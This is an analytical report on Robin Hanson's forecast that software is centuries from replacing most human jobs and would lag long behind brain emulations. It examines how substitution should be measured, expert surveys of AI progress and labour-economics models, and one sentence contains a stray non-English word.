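# How far software is from substituting for most human jobs, and how long the gap would last after brain emulations

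## The claim and what it assumes

A brain emulation is a working computer copy of a particular person's brain. Nobody has made one yet. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which such copies, which he calls "ems", do nearly all the work. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University and a former AI researcher, and his book depends on two forecasts about ordinary software. He expects software to take centuries to become able to replace most human workers if it keeps improving at its past rate. He also expects most of that gap to remain when ems arrive, so ems would hold the jobs for a long time before software could do them.

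### Ems and ordinary software

The book's *Introduction* and opening chapters describe making an em by scanning a brain finely enough to record each cell's features and connections, then programming a computer to pass signals between simulated cells connected in the same way. If the copy is accurate enough, it would respond to what it sees and hears much as the original person would. Someone could talk to it and persuade it to take a job.

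In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that brain emulation requires cheap, fast parallel computers, scanners that record a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, and a model of each type of brain cell. Each model has to capture how the cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends out signals.

In Hanson's account, making an em, or brain emulation, doesn't require understanding how the brain thinks. He compares it to moving a program from an old computer to a new one. A programmer could study the old program, guess how it works and write a new version. Or the programmer could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and move the program across without knowing how it works. An em is a brain moved in the second way, so its makers don't know how to edit it. In Hanson's scenario they can switch an em on or off, copy it, erase it,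 change its speed and find a limited number of useful tweaks, but they can't move a skill from one em to another.

Conventional AI is software that people build by any method other than copying a brain. Hanson's "usual methods" included statistics as well as hand-written code, so today's language models count as conventional AI. The book's section on artificial intelligence describes the field more narrowly, as researchers trying to design and write software that does what the brain does. Developers make a language model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until it predicts text well. The model learns from what people have written, so it imitates people in a sense, but nobody scans a brain to make it. Every job it learns to do is therefore progress for conventional AI.

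Nick Bostrom (2014) warned in *Superintelligence* that a push towards emulation might instead produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's organisation without reproducing any brain faithfully. By the definition above, this is conventional AI, since it copies no particular person. Money spent on brain research could therefore speed the arrival of the software that Hanson expects to come last.

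Hanson separates these two routes partly because they would affect jobs so differently. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with a digital-economy group at MIT, he said that ordinary software is very unlike a person, so people and software can each keep the many tasks they do better. An em is so like a person that if it outperforms people at some jobs, it probably does so at most jobs. On this view, software replaces human work gradually, while ems replace almost none until they are very good and then replace nearly all of it at once.

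That is also why the start of the *em era* needs a careful definition. Calum Chace, who writes about AI, objected that the first emulations would be rough approximations of their originals. In *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson agreed, but replied that the em era starts only when ems are cheaper than humans for most jobs. He noted that a person on recreational drugs is a very good emulation of a normal human but is worth much less at most jobs. By this definition, the em era would not start with a laboratory demonstration of a talking copy of somebody's brain, or with a company's flawless em that cost more to run than a person's salary.

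### Doublings and subjective time

Hanson measures the wait for software in two unusual units, and the claim is easy to misread without them.

An *economic doubling* is the time it takes total economic output to double. Hanson puts it at about 15 years for today's world economy, or growth of a little under 5 percent a year. At that pace, an economy that produces $100 billion of goods and services this year would produce $200 billion a year in 15 years and $400 billion a year in 30. If its doubling time fell to one month, it would reach an annual rate of $400 billion in two months.

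Hanson expects an em economy to double roughly every month. He argues that factories today can make machines quickly but can't make workers to go with them. Once they can make both, output can grow about as fast as factories can reproduce their own contents. He also finds a loose precedent in history. By his estimates, the economy of human foragers doubled about every 250,000 years, that of farmers about every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years, with fairly abrupt changes between these growth rates. He admits that the pattern has only a few data points and that nobody understands it well.

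*Subjective time* is time as an em experiences it. An em running at a thousand times human speed, which is Hanson's guess for the typical em, would live through about two years and nine months in a day of clock time, and about 83 years in a month. In his *Book Review*, Scott Alexander (2016) gave the example of an em that experiences a century in a week, which would require running about 5,200 times faster than a human brain. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, so an em at a thousand times human speed would cost about a thousand times as much per hour of clock time as one at human speed.

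Put the two units together and a month in which the economy doubles is also most of a lifetime for a typical em. The em world would look frantic to a human observer and fairly stable to the ems in it. Hanson says the early em era might last only a year or two by the clock and feel like several millennia to typical ems. (At exactly a thousand times human speed, a year or two comes to one or two thousand years, so "several" needs somewhat faster ems or a somewhat longer era.)

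### The two halves of the claim

One half of the claim is that, at past rates of progress, conventional AI that can substitute for most human workers is centuries away. In his talk, Hanson estimated two to four centuries, based on what experienced AI researchers told him about progress in their own fields. His view had changed little by September 2019, when he told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several.

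The forecast assumes that progress continues "at past rates", so it can fail because Hanson measured the past rate badly or because the rate changed. He argued against the second possibility on the grounds that innovation in most fields comes as many small improvements with an occasional larger one, and he saw no sign that AI was different. He was sceptical that a research team would find a grand theory of intelligence that makes everything else easy, as some people expect. He told AI Impacts that, seen from outside, the AI boom of the time looked like the earlier booms, each of which had its own impressive demonstrations. He also suggested evidence that people can check. Examples of a single innovation that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence, and he wanted someone to track the automation of American jobs as a possible measure of AI progress.

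The other half of the claim concerns what happens after ems arrive. According to the book's chapter summaries, conventional AI will then be "less than halfway to human level abilities", and the em economy will double many times (about ten, in Hanson's own worked example) before software covers the rest. Hanson accepts that ems would bring such software sooner, since a faster economy innovates faster, in software as in everything else. But he denies that software would pull far ahead of the rest of the economy. If software roughly keeps pace, closing the gap takes about the same number of economic doublings, however quickly they happen. A wait of a century or more at today's pace of growth could shrink to less than a calendar year and still span many working lives for the ems.

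Critics and defenders of the book can misunderstand each other here. Someone who says "conventional AI will arrive within a year of the first cheap ems" sounds like an opponent of Hanson but may be agreeing with him. To contradict him, they have to say that it would arrive within very few doublings of the economy, which at his growth rates means weeks.

Many of Hanson's readers objected that even if ems came first, ordinary AI would arrive a few hours later. Hanson could not dismiss this, because *The Age of Em* is almost entirely about the period in between, with chapters on em wages, cities, law, politics and romance. Wages need time to fall to the cost of running an em, and customs need time to form, so if ordinary AI followed within hours, nearly all of the book would describe a society that never existed.

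### What the claim depends on

The claim about software could be true even if nobody ever builds an em. The claim about the em era applies only if ems come before conventional AI, and Alexander doubted that they would. He observed that engineers have usually built things from scratch before they understood the biological version. They made cars with combustion engines instead of imitation muscles, and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane did not flap its wings. By that analogy, engineers should reach conventional AI before ems. If so, there would be no em era, and Hanson's forecast about the gap would not apply, though it would not exactly be wrong. The analogy is suggestive at best, because emulation is meant to work without an understanding of the whole brain. But it still requires understanding the cells, and Alexander thought Hanson underestimated how hard even slavish copying is.

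A reader could also accept that, at past rates, software is centuries away from doing most human jobs, but reject Hanson's claim about the gap because they think millions of fast, tireless, emulated computer scientists would close it within a few doublings. Hanson would have to answer that these emulations would speed up other kinds of innovation nearly as much, or that extra researchers add less than one would expect.

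In *Book review*, posted in May 2016, the blogger Peter McCluskey called Hanson's main assumptions "moderately controversial". The ones he found most uncertain all come from the idea that human-level intelligence is hard to understand because it requires complex systems. Hanson assumes it is hard enough that ems live through many subjective centuries before anyone builds AI from scratch. For similar reasons, he assumes it will be a long time before anyone can re-engineer ems into something dramatically different. He allows for moderate improvements fairly early, which at most double an em's IQ, but argues that they would change little. McCluskey found Hanson's reasons "somewhat plausible" and predicted that they would convince few sceptics.

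McCluskey's point is more damaging than its mild tone suggests, because it links two assumptions that look separate, that conventional AI is a long way off and that ems will stay recognisably human. Researchers who learned enough about how minds work to write one from scratch could presumably also start to redesign ems, and the reverse seems likely too. A single advance in understanding could therefore undo both assumptions. McCluskey also raised the odder possibility that small changes to an emulated bonobo might produce something superhuman, which would need only a slight change to Hanson's assumption about how far anyone can tweak a brain. He also complained that Hanson, whose analysis implies that dangerous superintelligent software is unlikely to come early, does not say what to do about a modest chance of a huge disaster. McCluskey still thought the book valuable, even for readers who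 give its scenario much less than a 50 percent chance.

Hanson at first expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held. Without that condition, the figure was at least 10 percent in the passage that Alexander quoted in 2016, and 5 percent in the version that Hanson quoted later in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. In that later post he raised it to 80 percent, because he had come to think that ems could keep a good deal of work even alongside capable software. His book might then be a fair guide to their world whether or not conventional AI stays centuries away.

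Judging the claim requires first deciding what would count as software substituting for most human jobs. The next questions are how far past progress suggests software still has to go, how well it now does real work, whether wages and employment show any effect, and when the remaining gap might close. The questions about ems are when they could exist and at what cost, how many doublings software would then still need to catch up, whether emulated researchers would shorten the wait, and whether ems would still have jobs once the software was good enough.

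## Deciding what counts as substituting for most jobs

Software can take over most of a country's work by one measure and hardly any of it by another. People who disagree about Hanson's claim often use different measures without noticing. In one large survey of AI researchers, changing the question's wording moved the expected date by about 70 years.

### Five measures of substitution

Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, measures substitution by money, weighting work tasks by how much people pay to get them done. He concludes that humans are still far more valuable than robots because they earn far more in total. The *pay-weighted share* is the fraction of all money paid for work that goes to machines and software rather than people. If robots became better than humans at almost every task, Hanson expects that almost all of this money would go to the robots or their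 owners. He made the same point in an io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, comparing what we spend to "rent" workers with what we spend to rent machines. The measure gives an hour of surgery more weight than an hour of stacking shelves. It also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what a machine could do, because it uses what buyers already pay for.

Another approach is to count the tasks that software can do. Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wrote that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. Economists like to count tasks because technology seldom takes over a whole occupation at once. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* gives secretaries and software engineers as examples. Technology has changed their daily work dramatically without replacing either occupation.

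A count of whole jobs would miss all of that change, but it is closer to what people usually mean by a machine taking someone's job. It is also harder for software to score well on, because failing at one task can spoil the rest. The economist Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that nobody wants a cook who follows most of the recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat. If software gets each of ten tasks right 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right only about 60 percent of the time.

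Both counts can leave out cost. A machine that does a job well but costs more than the worker's wage won't replace anyone. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, firms switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same. That is a reason to count only the work that software can do more cheaply than a person.

Alternatively, one can count the work that software actually does. This is what affects people's jobs, but it lags behind what software can do because *diffusion* (the spread of a capable technology into use) takes time. Firms have to try the software, reorganise around it and sometimes wait for a regulator.

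Measures of ability also need a person to compare the machine with. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a survey question about when machines would do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human at each task. The median human can't remove an appendix, so a machine could pass that test at surgery and still be too unskilled for a hospital to use.

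Hanson is inconsistent about which threshold his estimate of two to four centuries refers to. In *Human Legacies*, he первый applies it to the median subfield of AI reaching human level, and later to ordinary robots doing almost all jobs. But if only half the subfields had reached human level, software might still be unable to do many jobs.

### Two wordings, seventy years apart

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked when AI would outperform people at everything, and worded the question in two ways for different groups of respondents.

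One group, of 1,714 people, gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines working without help could do every task better than people and at lower cost. The other group, of 774 people, gave dates for "full automation of labor", when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore roles such as juror where being human is itself an advantage.

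The combined forecast gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task by 2047 and at every occupation by 2116. The two dates were also far apart in earlier surveys, at 2061 and 2136 in the 2016 survey and 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey.

These answers are hard to reconcile. In *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former employee of AI Impacts reports that Katja Grace originally meant "task" to be broad enough to include a whole occupation. If so, machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for tasks could not be earlier than the date for occupations.

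Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap but suggest several possibilities. They told only the group answering about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the other group may have allowed for a disaster. Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption when they read the phrase "full automation of labor". Or they may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work.

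The former employee finds none of these explanations fully satisfying and doubts that most respondents read the wording closely enough for the clause about disruption to matter. And if physical work explains the gap, researchers must expect robotics to take more than 50 years to match the human hand, even with help from very capable AI. The former employee's best guess is that people imagine a "task" as narrow and well specified, while an occupation also includes vague responsibilities.

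The examples may have encouraged this. Before the main question, respondents in the tasks group each considered four specific tasks from a list that included folding laundry and writing a song. Those in the occupations group considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, the kind of work they know best, perhaps because they see more of the obstacles there.

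Hanson gave a similar explanation in 2019, when he told AI Impacts that this kind of inconsistency in an earlier survey was "bothersome". He said that people who think about something abstractly rely on simple theories and neglect messy details, which they notice when they think about a particular case. On this view, the later date is the more careful answer. But the 2116 date is also uncertain. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually no more than 50 years ahead, so any later date for them comes from extending a curve. Even for the question about tasks, this format gave a 50% chance in 34 years, compared with 17 years when respondents named the year themselves.

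Neither date tests Hanson's claim directly, since he wrote about *most* jobs and the survey asked about *all* of them. A researcher who expected software to do 80 percent of jobs by 2040 and the last few by 2150 would have given 2150 as the date for full automation. An older survey used an easier standard, a machine that could do "most human professions" as well as a typical human. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) noted that such definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. Forecasters have revised their dates since the 2023 figures, but the problem with the wording remains.

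### A job with ten tasks

Suppose a job has ten tasks that each take a tenth of the worker's day, and software learns to do nine of them instantly. The worker can spend the whole day on the tenth task and finish ten times as much work. In general, if software takes over a fraction *s* of the working time, output per worker rises by a factor of up to 1/(1 − *s*). That factor is 10 when *s* is 0.9 and 100 when *s* is 0.99.

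In practice, the gain is usually smaller, because someone has to check the software's output. If checking takes 5 percent of the time that the nine tasks used to take, each piece of work takes 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145 of a day, and output rises about sevenfold.

Now suppose the worker earns $300 a day and the software costs $30 a day. The five measures give very different results for this one job:

| Measure | Result |
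|---|---|
| Tasks that software can do | 90 percent |
| Whole jobs that software can do | None |
| Tasks that software can do more cheaply than a person | 90 percent |
| Tasks that software actually does | 0 before the firm adopts it, 90 percent after |
| Pay-weighted share | 0 before the firm adopts it, about 9 percent after ($30 of $330) |

Whether the worker keeps the job depends on demand. If each worker produces ten times as much, customers have to buy ten times as much to keep everyone employed. The elasticity of demand measures how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, competition pushes the price down to a tenth of what it was and, for simplicity, the software is free. With an elasticity of 1, customers buy ten times as much and the firm still needs 100 workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only about 3.2 times as much and the firm needs 32. With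 an elasticity of 1.5, they buy about 32 times as much and it needs 316.

Optimists and pessimists about partly automated jobs disagree about whether enough work will remain to keep people employed. In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 percent. The economist Joshua Gans replied in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this is one possible outcome. Lawyers who no longer review routine documents might give clients better advice at a lower price and attract more work. Or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers doing it.

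The remaining task can also become more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks that all affect the quality of the result. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better, so workers' income can rise while automation is partial. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that add up the tasks exposed to automation will overstate how many people lose work.

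None of this protects the worker if software can also do the tenth task. Employment in an occupation can hold steady or even grow until software can do nearly all of the work, and then collapse.

### Employment, cost and comparative advantage

Employment does not necessarily fall as tasks are automated. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both did many routine tasks that computers could take over. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent while their employment grew by 175 percent. They attribute the difference to whether automation removes the easy part of a job or the expert part. If it removes the easy part, fewer people qualify for what is left, and those who do can earn more. If it removes the expert part, more people can do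 the job, but at lower pay.

Hanson and Keller Scholl, in *No Recent Automation Revolution*, found that across 832 American jobs between 1999 and 2019, those that became more automated did not, on average, change in pay or employment. Steady employment figures are therefore weak evidence of how much has been automated, because they could reflect either little automation or a lot of automation offset by growing demand.

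People also confuse capability with cost. An AI system might draft a contract as well as a paralegal but use $400 of computing, when the paralegal would charge $150. No firm would use the system, even though it can do the work. If the cost of computing halved every year, the system would become cheaper than the paralegal in about 17 months, even if its ability did not improve.

Because of comparative advantage, it might still pay to employ people even if software were better than them at everything, as long as computers were scarce. Suppose that in an hour a large computer can either produce $500 of drug research or do the bookkeeping for 20 shops, while a person can do the bookkeeping for one. Using the computer for bookkeeping would give up $500 of research, or $25 per shop. A shop would therefore do better to hire a person for anything less than $25 an hour, even though the computer is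 20 times as productive at bookkeeping.

But the wage in this argument may not be enough to live on. If people built so many computers that an extra hour of computing was worth only $20, the most a shop would pay a person would fall to $1 an hour. The person's work also has to be worth more than the trouble of hiring and supervising them. So an economy could have full employment while nearly all the money paid for work went to machines. Substitution would then be absent from employment figures but almost complete when measured by the pay-weighted share.

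### Desk work and physical work

Some tests of AI progress leave out physical work, so software could pass them without being able to do tasks such as changing a bedpan. FutureSearch, for example, compared forecasters' dates using the point at which machines could automate "most purely cognitive labor" with better quality, speed and cost than humans.

Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated how much work falls on each side of this line in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?*, a study of social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic. They classified every occupation by whether people could do it entirely at home and counted the workers in each. They found that 37 percent of American jobs qualified, accounting for 46 percent of wages. These figures imply that a job people can do at home pays about 45 percent more, on average, than one they can't.

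Working at home is a rough stand-in for working wholly on a computer. Many nurses and mechanics also spend part of the day at a screen, and some people make physical things at home. By this estimate, software that took over every job people can do at home would still leave people in the United States with more than half of today's jobs and slightly more than half of today's wages. The share left would be larger in poorer countries, where Dingel and Neiman found fewer such jobs. By either measure, software that substituted for most jobs would have to do at least some work that needs a body.

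### More than half of all pay

The main difficulty with the pay-weighted share is that software becomes cheap when it succeeds, so its share can stay small even as it does more of the work. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* makes this point about computers, which have spread into almost every kind of work but still account for only a small fraction of spending.

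Suppose a country pays $100 billion a year for work, $90 billion to people and $10 billion to machines. Software then takes over half of what people do, which used to cost $45 billion, and does it for a tenth of the price. Customers spend the $40.5 billion they save on other things that people make, so people now receive $85.5 billion and machines $14.5 billion. Measured at the old prices, machines now do 55 percent of the original work, but their share of pay has risen only from 10 to 14.5 percent.

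Two pseudonymous writers disagreed online about which of these figures to use. In *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, ParrotRobot (2025) was puzzled by OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, but ParrotRobot thought it would make no sense to say that farm machines now do most of the economy's valuable work, and preferred to measure the share after the economy has adjusted. The other writer, robo, replied that someone in 1800 who used that measure would see how little we now spend on farm machinery and conclude that it had not mattered much.

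Robo is right that today's prices are the better guide to how much a technology has changed the world, but Hanson's claim is about how much work remains for people, and later for ems. If software does a great deal of work at almost no cost, and most of the money still goes to people, then human abilities are still scarce and cheap ems would find plenty of work. Once software can do the remaining work too, that money goes to software instead, and the pay-weighted share rises towards 100 percent however cheap the software is.

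In this report, software counts as substituting for most human jobs when machines and software receive more than half of all the money paid for work, after spending has adjusted. In an em economy, ems count as people, because the question is then whether conventional AI has taken their work. The test includes physical jobs and takes account of cost, and a job with one indispensable human task doesn't count as fully automated. But the share going to machines and software can stay low for years after software has become capable, because firms are slow to adopt new tools, so a low share today doesn't by itself show that capable software is centuries away.

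## Estimating the distance from past progress

Hanson's figure of two to four centuries comes from asking AI researchers, over several years, how far their own part of the field had come in the last twenty years compared with how far it still had to go to match people. Their answers are estimates of *fractional progress*, the share of the distance to human ability that a field covers in a given period. If a field has covered a tenth of the distance in twenty years, the whole distance should take two hundred years at the same pace.

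### About fifteen answers

In 2012 Hanson presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI, the area he had worked in two decades earlier. After hearing the other talks, he guessed that in about twenty years the topics he knew best had come 5 to 10 percent of the way, without noticeably speeding up. A few other longtime researchers there roughly agreed. Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate* began as a blog post about that conference, and he added to it until September 2017 as he met more experts. The last column below applies his arithmetic to some of the answers.

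| Expert | Subfield | Year asked | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | 2013 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Claire Cardie | Language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Already past human level | 0 |
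| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a set of rules, as in drawing up a timetable. Nearly all the other experts said 5 or 10 percent. Hanson asked about each field as people conceived it twenty years earlier because otherwise, he argued, experts could redefine the field in hindsight to include only what had gone well.

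This was an informal survey of people Hanson happened to meet, with one or two people speaking for each subfield, and their answers aren't very consistent. Kautz's figure for language was half of Cardie's, even though Hanson asked him three years later and he had noticed progress speeding up. Faltings thought constraint satisfaction had passed human level twenty years earlier, and Kautz thought it had been at human level then and had since passed it. But Francesca Rossi, an expert in the closely related field of constraint reasoning, said 10 percent and thought progress was slowing.

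### From percentages to centuries

If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years, the whole distance takes *T*/*f* years at that pace, and *T*/*f* − *T* years remain. An answer of 5 percent in 2012 gives 20/0.05 = 400 years in total. Twenty had already passed, so 380 remained in 2012 and 372 in 2020. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* ("HLAI" is human-level AI), a reanalysis of Hanson's answers, also gives a median of 372 years from 2020. An answer of 10 percent gives 200 years in total, so "two to four centuries" is the total time, counted from about 1992.

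Dividing by a small percentage greatly magnifies any error in it. An expert who says 4 percent implies a total of 500 years, and one who says 6 percent implies 333. Probably no one can tell 4 percent from 6 percent by thinking back over a career.

To get from subfields to AI as a whole, AI Impacts also assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. In his book, Hanson treats that as the optimistic case, since half the subfields would still be below human level.

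### Newer researchers imply shorter waits

AI Impacts had put nearly the same question to machine learning researchers in 2016. The full wording is in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents considered three points: where their area was when they started working in it, where it was now, and where it would need to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". They then estimated how much of the distance from the first point to the last the area had covered. The implied waits were far shorter than Hanson's, and they depended heavily on how long people had been in the field:

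| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | About 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |

AI Impacts made the experience comparison after Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in a field. The comparison accounts for much of the gap between the surveys, though eight people are very few to base a conclusion on. Some of the remaining gap may come from the choice of fields. Hanson's experts included specialists in analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, while the 2016 survey covered only machine learning researchers.

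One possible reason veterans imply longer waits is that progress had sped up. If a field has covered 5 percent of the distance in twenty years, including 2.7 points in the last five, a veteran of the whole period would calculate that 380 years remain. A colleague who arrived five years ago has seen the field cover 2.7 of the 97.7 points left at the time, and would calculate about 176 years. They agree on the facts but measure progress over different periods. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

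Hanson prefers another explanation, that veterans judge better. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that researchers in the 1960s thought a machine that could play chess could do anything. Someone who has since watched many methods fail on many problems can look at an impressive program and list the assumptions that made its task easier. Newcomers overrate such programs because they can't identify those assumptions.

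The pattern could also come from the way people answer such questions. If a typical newcomer had been in the field for five years, a wait of 24 years from 2020 corresponds to an answer of about 15 percent. For someone with twenty years' experience, a wait of 142 years corresponds to about 12 percent. So the two groups may have named almost the same fraction. If people tend to say "ten or fifteen percent" however long they have worked in the field, the answers of those with longer careers will imply longer waits, and the difference is not evidence about AI or their judgement.

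Hanson's method gave the same date as a direct question in the larger survey, rather than a later date. Respondents who were asked when there would be an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task gave a median of 40 years from 2016. That is 36 years from 2020, the same as the figure from fractional progress.

### What is a percentage of the way?

Nobody has defined the distance that these percentages measure. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference shows how much this matters. In *Video In Sentences Out*, Barbu, Bridge and colleagues (2012) built a system that wrote sentences about short video clips. It looked for 25 kinds of object in each frame, followed them from frame to frame, and used their movements and people's postures to choose among 48 verbs. It then formed a sentence using a vocabulary of 118 words. They tested it on 749 clips averaging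 about 15 seconds, with three sentences for each clip.

In *Video In Sentences Out*, human judges rated 26.7 percent of the system's sentences as true, and only 7.9 percent as both worth saying and about the main event. Even with three attempts, the system produced a true sentence for only about half of the clips. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive, once you understand just how hard the problem is".

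The system had come about a quarter of the way to human ability as measured by the share of its sentences that were true, and about 8 percent of the way as measured by the share that described something important. By vocabulary it had come less than 1 percent of the way, since an adult English speaker knows tens of thousands of words. Depending on the measure, Hanson's arithmetic would give a wait of decades, centuries or millennia for the same system on the same day.

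In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu rejected extrapolations to "centuries" like Hanson's and proposed other units. They suggested listing the core abilities AI would need for a very broad economic effect, then counting how many it had gained in the last 10 or 15 years. They also measured progress by computing power, which they said had grown by 9 or 10 orders of magnitude in ten years of AI progress. These units are easier to check than a general impression, but someone still has to decide which abilities belong on the list and how much computing power is enough.

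Subfields are also awkward units for measuring this distance. A few of them might be enough for most work, or, as AI Impacts notes, some necessary ones may not exist yet. Software outperformed people at constraint satisfaction for decades without taking over most of anyone's job. Subfields also advance together. From about 2012, deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, improved vision, speech and translation. An expert asked about only one of those subfields would have had little reason to expect progress in the others to help.

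### If the pace changes

The assumption of a steady pace matters most. If the pace of the field that covered 5 percent of the distance in twenty years doubles every five years, its first four five-year periods contributed 0.33, 0.67, 1.33 and 2.67 percentage points. The next four contribute 5.3, 10.7, 21.3 and 42.7, which brings the total to 85 percent after another twenty years. The field then covers the remaining distance in a little over a year, so the whole wait is about 21 years, compared with 380 at a steady pace.

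A researcher would surely notice a pace that doubled every five years. If it doubled only every twenty, the field would have covered 2.1 points in its first decade and 2.9 in its second, and most people would probably report no noticeable acceleration. The remaining wait would then be 68 years. Neither calculation is a forecast, since the doubling might not continue. They show that a report of steady progress from memory cannot rule out a wait several times shorter than the one Hanson calculated.

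Steady progress in the past also depended on inputs that were growing very fast. The 2016 survey told respondents that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper over the previous ten years, and asked how much progress AI would have made if it had become only 5 times cheaper. The median answer was half as much. If the old pace requires a 20-fold improvement every decade, another 372 years at that pace would require hardware about 10^48 times cheaper, which is far beyond what physics seems to allow. Hardware would therefore stop improving long before the 372 years were over. Either progress would then slow, and the wait would be longer than Hanson says, or the last part of the distance is much easier to cover than the percentages suggest. The second seems more likely, because human brains run on only about 20 watts.

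Hanson can't easily dismiss the hardware argument, because he has suggested that better hardware makes better algorithms possible. Peter McCluskey, on his blog Bayesian Investor, thought this suggestion was less than 50 percent likely to be right. The one study Hanson cited for it is equally consistent with a third factor driving progress in both hardware and algorithms. If McCluskey is right, the hardware argument is somewhat weaker, but the survey respondents still thought that hardware mattered a great deal.

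Hanson's main reason for expecting no acceleration is that people have been wrong about it before, and he was one of them. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about dramatic new AI programs, concluded that machines must be close to surpassing people at most thinking, and left for Silicon Valley to join in. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson says that dramatic AI demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He wrote this when GPT-3, an early language model, and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. By then his median date for human-level AI was about 2150, earlier than the 2392 his survey implied. But he was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it.

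He told AI Impacts that large jumps are rare. As evidence, he said that the best locomotive at any given time improved fairly smoothly, and that citations are spread among papers in much the same way in every academic field, with the few most-cited papers receiving a small share of the total. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, was a bigger jump than smooth progress would produce, but he thought it was no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

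These arguments work well against the claim that one remarkable program shows human-level AI is near. They work less well against the claim that progress will accelerate, because it can do so without large jumps if small improvements arrive faster. The history of false alarms also weakens Hanson's own method, because he asked experts to judge distance and the false alarms support his remark that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain."

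Hanson accepted one exception. "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant," he told AI Impacts. His own survey contained signs of such a change. His respondents in 2012 saw no acceleration, but three in 2015 and 2016 did, and all three said it had begun only in the last few years. Overall, four of the nine people whose views on acceleration he recorded thought progress was speeding up. In his talk on the book, he still described the typical answer as "no noticeable acceleration".

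### The surveyed subfields today

The system that Hanson praised in 2012 had a fixed list of verbs and objects. General-purpose models such as Google's Gemini now take in an hour or more of ordinary video at a time and describe in open-ended prose who did what and in what order. They make mistakes, but researchers test them with much harder questions about events spread over long recordings. No current score is directly comparable with the 26.7 percent because the clips and questions are different, but a system that failed to produce one true sentence for half of its 15-second clips would now attract little interest.

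Language processing allows a sharper check of these estimates. At the pace Cardie reported in 2013, the field would have covered about 33 percent of the distance to human ability by 2026, and at Kautz's pace, 15 percent. In 2014 Peter Norvig, then at Google, told Hanson that speech recognition and translation had become usable but that "deeper question answering" still had far to go. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the forecasts in two expert surveys with what AI had achieved by about the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022. By his grading, which he calls difficult and subjective, AI could already transcribe accented speech as well as a person and answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, as long as the answers were easy to find online, but it could not yet translate as well as a fluent human. Models have improved a great deal since. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened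 with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes models that complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional a full day, usually from instructions in ordinary English. For such models, 15 percent of the way to human ability with language seems far too low, and 33 percent seems too low as well.

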